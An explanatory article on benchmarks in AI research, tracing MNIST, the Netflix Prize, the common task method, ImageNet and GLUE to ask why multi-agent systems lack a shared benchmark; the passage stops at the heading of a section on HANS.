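# Shared benchmarks for multi-agent systems: why they are scarce, and what ImageNet and GLUE did for their fields

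## What is a benchmark, and when does a field share one?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed task for comparing systems. It includes data or a simulated environment, a scoring rule, and a procedure that every entrant follows. Computer vision and language research advanced for years on benchmarks shared by their whole communities, above all ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, which may be programs or robots, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Researchers have published many tests for such systems, but as of December 2026 none has the standing that ImageNet and GLUE had in their fields.

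There are many multi-agent tests, but few are shared. A shared benchmark is one that groups other than its authors use in the same version and under the same rules, so that results accumulate. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a combination of data and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as its framework for comparing methods. By their definition, a test that only its makers run is not yet a benchmark. But authors often call a test a benchmark as soon as they publish it, so a field can have many benchmarks without having a shared one.

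### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats four things as the components of any benchmark for prediction: a task, split data, a metric, and a leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that became a standard exercise after 1998, has all four. The task is to say which digit, from zero to nine, an image shows. The data are 70,000 grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which its makers split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for a held-out test, which systems neither train nor tune on. The metric is the share of test digits that a program gets right or wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the makers, kept the leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by their score, on his personal website.

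Procedure also belongs on the list, as LeCun's leaderboard illustrates. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the ranking as it stood in February 1999. A nearest-neighbor method, which labels a new image by looking up the most similar training images, had an error rate of 5.0 percent on the original digits and 2.4 percent when its users first straightened the slanted ones. Without an agreed rule for preparing the images, a reader could attribute that difference to a better algorithm.

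The score itself has a short formula. For a model f and a held-out test of n items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. On MNIST the penalty is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so the formula gives the share of mistakes. LeNet-5, one of the neural networks on the 1999 list, stood at 0.8 percent, or about 80 digits in 10,000. The leader, at 0.7 percent, was ahead by roughly ten digits.

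Researchers use the error on those 10,000 digits to estimate the expected error, which is the average over all the digits a model might be given from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the measured error can serve as this estimate when the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

A benchmark for agents usually replaces the list of questions and answers with an environment, a simulated or physical world that changes with each action. The metric measures what happens in that environment, such as points, wins or minutes to finish. The held-out part may consist of maps, starting positions or partners that the agent did not encounter in training.

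### From training to a published rank

The Netflix Prize, a contest that the video company ran from 2006 to 2009, shows each step of a benchmark submission. Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and withheld another 2.8 million. Each team trained its program on the public ratings, predicted all the withheld ones, and submitted its predictions, at most once a day for most of the contest. Netflix scored them by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

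The company split the hidden ratings into two halves. It posted scores on one half to the public leaderboard and used the other half to decide the prize. No entrant knew which ratings were in which half. If a single set had served both purposes, teams could have used the daily feedback to fit their programs to the ratings that would decide the winner.

When the contest closed in July 2009, a team called The Ensemble led the public ranking with an error of 0.8553, against 0.8554 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. On the half of the test data that decided the prize, the two teams tied at 0.8567. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier. *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023) puts the winning improvement over the company's own method at about 10 percent.

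### Where the practice came from

Several groups compared results on machine learning's first benchmark, but it never became a standard for the field. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits by 50 writers onto punch cards. According to Hardt and Recht, Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs trained on 40 of the writers, tested on the other ten, and got about 60 percent wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and got 41.7 percent wrong, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7 percent. But fewer than twenty copies of the cards may have been sent out, Highleyman had left the subject by 1963, and the data had been forgotten by the time benchmarks became common in the late 1980s.

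The form of shared benchmark that lasted came out of a funding problem. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. He complained that they built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment." Most American speech research shrank or stopped. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman's obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech group from 1972, describes the group's solution, which was to compare alternative algorithms on stable training and testing sets, with metrics that a computer could calculate and that nobody changed afterward.

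Charles Wayne made this practice, which IBM had followed within one laboratory, a rule across laboratories in the speech program he started in 1986 at DARPA, the US defense department's research agency. All the sites in the program shared the training and test material and one automatic metric, an arrangement that became known as the common task method. Raji and colleagues list its elements as public training data, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their submissions. The foreword that DARPA printed with the papers of a March 1987 workshop lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT, BBN and Texas Instruments among the participants, and singles out two items for special attention, performance evaluation and the need for databases. The program's products included TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, already divided into a training and a test part.

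Liberman recalls that many researchers disliked the method because the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. He still credits it with making the field easier to enter, since newcomers received a defined task and the material to work on it, and with keeping funding stable for decades by demonstrating gradual progress. In his account, speech recognition and translation became usable through a very large number of small improvements, without any major breakthrough. This is the view of an admirer writing an obituary, and it doesn't establish what the field would have done otherwise. The mechanism he describes is plausible, though, because small improvements can only add up if people can detect them, which requires a common scale.

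Machine learning at large got its common data from David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine. He wanted to compare his own methods with rival ones, and in 1987 he put a collection of data sets on a public server. It grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which held more than 500 data sets by 2021. Researchers downloaded the data and scored their own results, with no independent check. Hardt and Recht count the repository among the reasons that training and testing on separate data became normal. By 1995, critics said that it let people publish dull papers about tiny gains on old data. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff later complained that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no visible effect on botany or mycology, a criticism that Raji and colleagues take up.

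### How a score can mislead

Wagstaff's complaint concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. The digits in MNIST, for example, came from two groups of writers. Employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the original training set, and high school students wrote the original test set. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting the data, so a model is tested on the same kinds of handwriting it was trained on. A high score is sound evidence that a model can read digits written by those two groups of Americans. The claim that it can read handwriting in general requires further assumptions about other writers, pens and scanners. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state such assumptions and look for evidence on each.

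Benchmark overfitting occurs when gains on a benchmark do not carry over to the broader ability it is meant to measure. Repeated use of one test set is often blamed, and researchers run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. If a group fixes its model before seeing the test, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the measured error on 10,000 items within about 1.4 percentage points of the expected error, with 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 models, all fixed in advance, the margin grows only to about 2.5 points, because it rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. This guarantee no longer applies once people look at a score, adjust the model and test again, as nearly everyone does.

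*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by Moritz Hardt from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that image classification models' accuracies change from one data set to the next, but their ranking mostly stays the same. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly even when its accuracy scores don't hold on other data sets.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a system's training data. When models train on large parts of the internet, outsiders generally can't tell what a model has already seen. The ranking of models can then be wrong too, since a weaker model may place higher because it was better prepared. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training just before the test.

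A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. The best MNIST result is about 99.87 percent, or about 13 errors on the 10,000 test images.

### Three communities that work on several agents

The first is multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which researchers use rewards to train several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. In a typical task, two simulated cooks share a cramped kitchen. They must fetch onions, fill a pot, and carry the soup to a counter, and both receive the same reward for each bowl they deliver. Either cook can block the other in the corridor. The score is the number of bowls they deliver in a fixed time.

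Swarm robotics deals with large groups of simple robots that sense only their immediate surroundings and have no central controller. In a foraging task, thirty small robots might search an arena for scattered pucks and bring them to a nest, and the score is the number of pucks delivered in ten minutes. Too many robots at the nest cause a traffic jam, so adding robots can lower the score.

Teams of language-model agents are the newest of the three. A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools and messages. When a team is given a fault in a large piece of software, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the work. It may send a second agent to find the faulty code and a third to write the repair, and then combine what they return. The team is scored on whether the repaired program passes automatic tests that the team has not seen.

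### Five criteria for a shared benchmark

The history above suggests what a test needs before a field can be said to share it.

1. A stable version. Two results are comparable only if both groups ran the same task under the same rules. MNIST's test set originally had 60,000 digits, and researchers settled on 10,000 of them; a score on the full set would not have matched anyone else's.
2. A held-out part, on which entrants neither train nor tune.
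3. Scoring that anyone can reproduce. The statistician David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), names three ingredients of easy reproduction: shared data, shared code and a set challenge. Contests often lack the code. Netflix received its winners' programs and published only descriptions of them.
4. Use by groups other than the authors.
5. A record of results over years, long enough to show whether methods are improving.

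A single laboratory can freeze a version of a benchmark, hide the test set and publish the scoring code, but outside use and a long record of results depend on whether other groups choose to spend time on it.

RoboCup, the robot soccer contest that began in 1997, has had both for decades. Escalante and Kruchinina count more than 25 editions and credit it with advances in robot control and in communication among agents. It is weaker on stability, because it has added leagues for rescue, service and industrial robots, and on reproducible scoring, because the robots compete live at the event. In TREC, a text-search contest from the same decade, entrants submit their systems' answers to a series of queries, and anyone who has those answers and the relevance judgments can score them again. But nobody can play a new robot team against an old one whose machines have been taken apart.

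## What did ImageNet do for computer vision?

Jia Deng and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, in 2009. The photographs and labels stay the same, so anyone can score a new program on them, which avoids RoboCup's difficulty with replaying old contests. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, used part of the collection, and the contest's data became the standard test of object recognition.

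### How the images got their labels

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. ImageNet's makers set out to cover most English nouns. By August 2014 they had found pictures for 21,841 of WordNet's groups, about 14.2 million images in all.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organizers' account of the contest's first five years, describes how the team collected and labeled the pictures. For each category, the team sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical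 Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then viewed the pictures alongside a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object.

Several workers voted on each picture. People agree on what a cat is more readily than on what a Burmese cat is, so the number of votes varied. At least ten people voted on each picture in a first sample from each category, and an algorithm used their agreement to estimate how reliable a given set of votes was. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the estimated confidence passed a fixed level. When the organizers later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, or 0.3 percent.

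### How the contest worked

The main task was to say which of 1,000 categories a photograph showed. The 2012 edition had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning, and 100,000 test images. PASCAL VOC, the established contest of the time, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet's organizers followed the common task method. They released the test images without labels, entrants uploaded their predictions to a server, and the results came out when the competition closed.

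Each image had one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple might lose the point only because the label was "strawberry". The organizers therefore allowed five guesses. If Cᵢ is the label of image i and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the guesses, the top-5 error on N images is

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. An image counts as a mistake only when all five guesses are wrong. Top-1 error, which researchers also report, counts only the first guess.

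| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |

The winning entry's error fell to 3.57 percent in 2015 and to 2.25 percent in 2017, the contest's last year. The organizers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and swapped in 90 dog breeds in 2012, so the first figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones. The categories and test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014. The test set had 100,000 images, so even small gaps were meaningful. GoogLeNet beat the runner-up in 2014 by 0.66 percentage points, and the two entries' 99.9 percent confidence intervals do not overlap.

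Sources give two error rates for AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, because its makers submitted more than one entry. The version trained only on the contest's training images had an error rate of 16.4 percent. Another version, also trained on a larger ImageNet release from fall 2011, reached 15.3 percent. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 percent, so AlexNet's lead was about 10 or 11 percentage points, depending on the entry. The 16.4 percent figure is fairer for comparing methods because the training data is then the same.

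### What the benchmark supplied

The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed measurements of local image patterns, condensed them into a summary of the image, and passed that summary to a fairly simple classifier. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which uses many layers and applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. It had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned directly from pixel values.

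Few vision researchers trusted such networks in 2012. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, quote three pioneers of the approach, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before that year's contest. These skeptics found the contest's comparison hard to dismiss because all the teams had the same training images, none had the test labels, and the organizers calculated the errors. Groups at Oxford, Amsterdam, Tokyo and Xerox had also entered methods they knew well and had every reason to tune, so nobody could suspect the Toronto team of beating poorly tuned versions of those methods.

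Other groups switched to deep convolutional networks within a year. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams did.

ImageNet also supplied training data. Researchers using Caltech 101, an earlier standard dataset, commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category, so few that a network of AlexNet's size could memorize them. The 2012 ImageNet contest provided 732 to 1,300 per category. Russakovsky and colleagues say that this quantity of data, efficient software and graphics processors together made it possible to learn from raw images without a hand-tuned series of steps.

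The data and the networks trained on it were also useful for other tasks. A researcher with a small collection of medical scans, for example, could start from a network that had already learned the 1,000 categories and adjust it, which takes far less data than starting from nothing. In the contest's object detection task, where a program must find and outline every object in a scene, entrants added the classification images to their training data. This raised the detection score of the University of Amsterdam's 2014 entry from 32.0 to 35.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. A 2013 entry from NEC gained only 1.3 points.

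### What it did not supply, and whether it caused the rise of deep learning

The network designs were older than ImageNet. Hardt and Recht trace multi-layer networks to the 1960s, when researchers extended Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 Perceptron, a machine that learned to sort 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes. LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, was already a convolutional network. Graphics processors also came from outside the benchmark, and they were not used only for neural networks. The team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects had used one to train a conventional classifier. ImageNet's contribution to techniques such as dropout was to spread them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them, and Freiesleben and Zezulka write that researchers adopted it because it improved ImageNet results.

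People in the field, including 2013 winner Matthew Zeiler, often name the 2012 contest as the trigger for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The timing and the speed with which other entrants switched support this view. But Dotan and Milli point out that a team around Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland had won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, the last only weeks before the ImageNet result. Deep networks had also produced promising results in speech recognition. None of this had a comparable effect, so a contest victory by a neural network can't be the whole explanation.

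Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made the difference. Many people took success on 1,000 categories as a sign that the method would work on vision in general, and perhaps beyond it. But Deng recalled that when ImageNet first appeared, skeptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognize one well.

Dotan and Milli also object to treating the result as a neutral verdict. The contest scored accuracy and did not penalize heavy use of data or computation, conditions under which deep learning does best. It could not show whether another method was better with only a few hundred examples. After 2012, researchers increasingly looked for progress in larger data sets and more computation. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI estimate that the computation used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half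 months afterward.

The objection limits what the contest established but doesn't overturn it. AlexNet was much better at the task everyone had agreed to attempt. That was evidence for deep learning where data and computation are plentiful, but it left open which method to prefer where they are scarce. Nobody can test how the field would have developed without ImageNet. Deep networks were already winning elsewhere and hardware was improving, so vision research would probably have adopted them anyway. The contest most likely made the change faster and more complete, and its training data probably contributed as much to this as its ranking.

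### Why reusing a test set should mislead

The contest kept its test labels hidden, but most papers did not depend on its server. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note that researchers mostly developed and tested their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels were public. Statistical theory gives reason to worry about reusing the same images this way for years.

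Hoeffding's inequality, the bound for models fixed in advance, says that for one model and n images the measured error misses the expected error by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For k models, the probability that at least one of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ, the risk one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

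ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 models, 50,000 images and a 5 percent risk, ε is 0.0103, or about one percentage point.

The guarantee fails once researchers adjust their models to earlier scores. Suppose someone submits 1,000 files of random answers to a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions. By chance, a typical file scores about 0.2 percentage points above or below 50 percent. They keep the files that scored above 50 percent, reverse every answer in the others, and take a majority vote on each question. The small advantages add up, and the combined file scores about 54.5 percent on this test. It would score about 50 percent on new questions, because it contains no knowledge of the subject.

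Feldman et al. (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in general, the worst error that feedback from a reused test set can produce grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of models tested and n is the number of test images. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, √(k/n) is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The exact error depends on a constant, but one of that order would exceed AlexNet's lead in 2012.

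ImageNet's 1,000 categories help because a wrong guess rules out only one of them, whereas a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one. Feldman and Hardt proved a smaller bound for m categories, the larger of √(k·log(n)/(mn)) and k/n, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. With m = 1,000 and the same k and n, this gives roughly 2 points. All these calculations assume a held-out test, which the StarCraft benchmark that became standard in multi-agent learning did not have.

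### What happened on fresh images

Recht and colleagues checked for overfitting by building a new ImageNet test set. They took 10,000 pictures from Flickr, one of the original sources, and used only uploads from a similar period. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions and layout that the original workers saw. Then they ran a decade's worth of published models on the new test set.

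Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. The best fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. In top-5 accuracy, the best model lost as much as the field had gained in about five years. The order, however, hardly changed. The model in first place moved to third, the one in fourth moved to first, and those ranked 21st and 64th kept their places. A straight line described the relation well:

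new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

To find the cause, the researchers split the drop into three parts. Write L_S for the error on the original test and L_S′ for the error on the new one, and L_D and L_D′ for the expected errors on the two sources from which the images came. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first term is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is any real difference between the two sets of pictures, and the third is chance, which amounts to about one point with 10,000 images. The slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were a little harder, but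 they acknowledge that they could not exclude a form of overfitting that affects every model by the same amount.

Their follow-up shows that even a small difference in the pictures could change accuracy. They assembled three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, and varied only how many workers had to agree that a picture showed its category. Accuracy averaged 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the least agreement was required, and 2.1 points higher when the most was required.

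Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that much of the drop came from the attempt to match the two sets. Each picture's agreement rate was based on only about ten workers, so some pictures passed the cut partly by luck and would show lower agreement if more people judged them. After the team measured agreement again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, so years of reuse can have done little damage.

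Contests provide a cleaner check because they can hold back images or records from the same source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) used data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions and splits its test data as Netflix did. The paper compared the public rankings with the final ones and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

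It is less clear why the worst case didn't happen. People who build image classifiers aren't trying to extract the answers, which was the purpose of the cheat with the random files. Recht and colleagues offer two further explanations. One is that researchers mostly take notice only when a model beats the previous best, so much less information leaks from the test than the number of evaluations suggests. The other is that nearly all the models are networks trained by similar methods on the same images, which leaves fewer ways to fit the test by accident. Their experiments could not distinguish between the two.

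### Does the ranking hold beyond ImageNet?

A new ImageNet test set still contains ImageNet-like pictures, so Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built ImageNot, a data set of noisy web material that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had earlier tested 16 ImageNet models on other image collections and found a nearly identical ranking.

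Hardt's 2025 book on benchmarks treats such results as still unexplained. In his essay, he writes that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." One of his examples is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes that more than 15,000 papers have used. Its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's.

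This is good evidence for using ImageNet to choose between designs, but it comes mostly from convolutional networks, so it is weaker evidence for very different methods. Recht and colleagues did include one older technique that didn't use a neural network, and it came last on both the old and the new images.

### Wrong labels, missing labels and backgrounds

The organizers' finding that 0.3 percent of labels were wrong understates the problem with ImageNet's labels, because an image can have several correct ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) that about 20 percent of the images have more than one plausible label. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2020) link this problem to how the labels were collected. Workers accepted or rejected a category that the search query had already proposed, rather than naming what they saw, and might have accepted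 another category just as readily.

Allowing five guesses reduces this problem, but the score ignores how reasonable the wrong guesses are. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program gets full marks if it answers "miniature schnauzer" along with four absurd labels, but none if it names two other kinds of schnauzer and the objects around the dog.

Lucas Beyer and colleagues (2020) had experts relabel ImageNet images and allowed several labels per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the differences between models then shrank. Some of the progress on the original labels may therefore have come from models getting better at predicting which of several correct labels the original annotators had approved. This matters most near the top of the ranking, where the gaps between models are small.

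Another weakness is that programs may identify an image from its background. Russakovsky and colleagues, who organized the challenge, took the best result any entry had achieved in each category and compared accuracy at naming an object with accuracy at both naming it and drawing a box around it. For very large things, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, accuracy was 96.4 percent for naming but only 73.4 percent when the box was also required. For large things, such as lions and killer whales, the figures were 97.0 and 82.4 percent. The organizers inferred that the very large objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a program name the picture without finding the object in it. This makes the accuracy score unreliable as a measure of how well a program recognizes the object itself, though the ranking can still hold if all the competing programs use the same cues.

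The same caution applies to the claim that machines surpassed people on ImageNet. It relies on a human top-5 error of 5.1 percent, which comes from one person who practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500. A second person, who had practiced on 100, got 12.0 percent wrong. Fine distinctions between breeds or species accounted for 37 percent of the first person's mistakes. GoogLeNet made few errors of that kind, but 21 percent of its mistakes involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the first person's. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, they also tested people on the new images that were hardest for the models, and the people did about as well on them as on the original images.

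## What did GLUE and SuperGLUE do for language research?

ImageNet's contest centered on one task, but language researchers worked on many, such as telling whether a film review is favorable or whether two questions mean the same thing. They usually designed a separate system for each. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English-language tasks into one benchmark with a single score. About fifteen months later, the best system outscored the paid annotators who had set the human baseline. SuperGLUE, a harder successor, was released in May 2019, and no system beat its human baseline until January 2021.

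### Nine tasks and one score

All nine tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) ask a program to judge a sentence or a pair of sentences. In CoLA, the program reads a sentence from the linguistics literature and decides whether it is grammatical. In MNLI, which tests natural language inference, it reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In an example given to the writers of SNLI, an older collection of the same kind, the premise is that two dogs are running through a field. This entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts that the pets are sitting on a couch, and is neutral on whether some puppies are running to catch a stick.

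GLUE's tasks vary greatly in size. MNLI has 393,000 training pairs, while WNLI, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, has 634. Wang and colleagues included small tasks on purpose. They expected these tasks to favor models that had already learned from other data, because a model that starts from nothing can't learn much from 634 examples.

Entrants ran their systems on the test sentences and uploaded the answers to a server, at most twice a day. For four of the nine tasks, nobody had published the test labels in any form. For the other five, keeping the test secret depended partly on the entrants' good faith.

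The GLUE score is a plain average. If sₜ is the score on task t, then

GLUE = (1/9) Σₜ sₜ

and a task with two metrics contributes the average of the two. BERT, a Google model from October 2018, scored 60.5 on CoLA. On MNLI it scored 86.7 on texts from the same kinds of sources as the training data and 85.9 on texts from other sources, which makes 86.3. Its nine task scores add up to 724.7, and dividing by nine gives 80.5.

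GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which doesn't count toward the average. It consists of 1,100 inference examples that experts wrote and tagged with the phenomenon each one tests, such as double negation. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0. Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample, and the best of the first systems reached 0.28.

### Why a suite favored pretrained models

Someone who wants to lead a ranking on one task can design a system around that task's peculiarities. If the ranking averages scores over nine tasks, they would have to do this nine times, so a method that works reasonably well on all of them becomes more attractive.

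BERT was such a method. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that they first trained a neural network on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15 percent of the word pieces and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels. For each GLUE task, they then added one output layer to a separate copy of the network and continued training it on that task's examples. This second stage, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Although each task had its own fine-tuned copy, all the copies came from a single pretrained network, which replaced a collection of special designs.

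Devlin and colleagues compared it with the best earlier result on each task. Those results, which came from different systems, averaged 74.0 without WNLI. GPT, a pretrained model that OpenAI had published a few months before, averaged 75.1, and the larger version of BERT averaged 82.1. The official scores, which include WNLI, are lower:

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best of GLUE's own baselines | 70.0 |
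| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several tasks | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | People | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

GLUE gave language researchers a common measure on which one general method could visibly beat many specialized ones. That method, pretraining, was already in use, and GLUE's best baseline used ELMo, a pretrained model that came before BERT. BERT also set records on tests outside the suite, so pretraining would have attracted attention anyway. ImageNet had supplied most of the training material for vision, but GLUE did not do the same for language, since BERT learned mainly from unlabeled text.

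### How the scores passed the human baseline

The human score of 87.1 comes from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They hired crowd workers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and had them label up to 500 test items. Five workers labeled each item, and the majority answer counted.

BERT trailed people by 6.6 points overall, but the gap varied widely by task. People led by 30.8 points on WNLI and by 23.5 on RTE, another inference task. These two tasks have the smallest training sets and account for more than nine-tenths of the overall gap. On QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent, BERT beat the annotators by 12.6 points on one of the two metrics. BERT had trained on 364,000 labeled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman had trouble even finding instructions that matched the labels. When they kept only items on which all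 five people agreed, the overall human lead grew to 10.2 points. They call their human baseline conservative, and linguistics PhD students had scored 4.9 points higher on CoLA than the crowd workers.

By early July 2019 the top GLUE score was 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human score. Part of the late progress came from WNLI, one of GLUE's tasks. For most of GLUE's first year, no system beat the 65.1 percent that a program gets on WNLI by always giving the more common answer. Then several groups generated extra training examples and reached 90.4 percent. A gain of that size adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, more than twice the margin over the human score.

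Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues created SuperGLUE (2019) to replace GLUE. They asked researchers for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They dropped tasks that had licensing problems or complicated formats, were too easy for BERT, or were too hard for people without special training. The final eight tasks include two from GLUE (RTE and a new form of the pronoun task) and add longer reading passages. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, while people scored 89.8.

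Models took about 20 months to beat the human score on SuperGLUE. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that Google's T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on January 5, 2021, and Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 a day later. In *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's researchers call the result a milestone but write that the model is "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

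### Guessing the answer from half the question

One reason for caution was known before GLUE appeared. To create the examples in SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that people under time pressure would fall back on habits. They trained a simple classifier, using only words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so on a sound data set the classifier should score close to the 34 or 35 percent achieved by always choosing the most common label.

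The classifier got 67.0 percent right on SNLI. On MNLI it got 53.9 percent right on familiar kinds of text and 52.3 percent on others. Writers had often produced contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody", entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, and neutral sentences by inventing a purpose. Researchers call such giveaways annotation artifacts. The writers may have picked up some of these habits from SNLI's example about the dogs, which used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

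Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which the classifier had guessed correctly, and hard ones. On MNLI's familiar texts, the best of three strong inference models scored 77.0 percent overall, 87.6 percent on the easy items and 64.1 percent on the hard ones. This shows that the overall score overstated the models' ability. The models may still have used the premise, since the best one got nearly two-thirds of the hard items right even though the cues in those hypotheses tend to point to a wrong answer.

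*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference data written by language models contains artifacts similar to those in data written by hurried crowd workers. In 2026, researchers were still developing training methods to make models rely less on the cues in SNLI, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

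GLUE's diagnostic set passed the same check. Classifiers given only the hypothesis scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent on it, about what chance would give. When the top average score on GLUE passed the human average in July 2019, performance on the diagnostic set was 0.42, about half the human score of 0.80.

### HANS and the wrong rule

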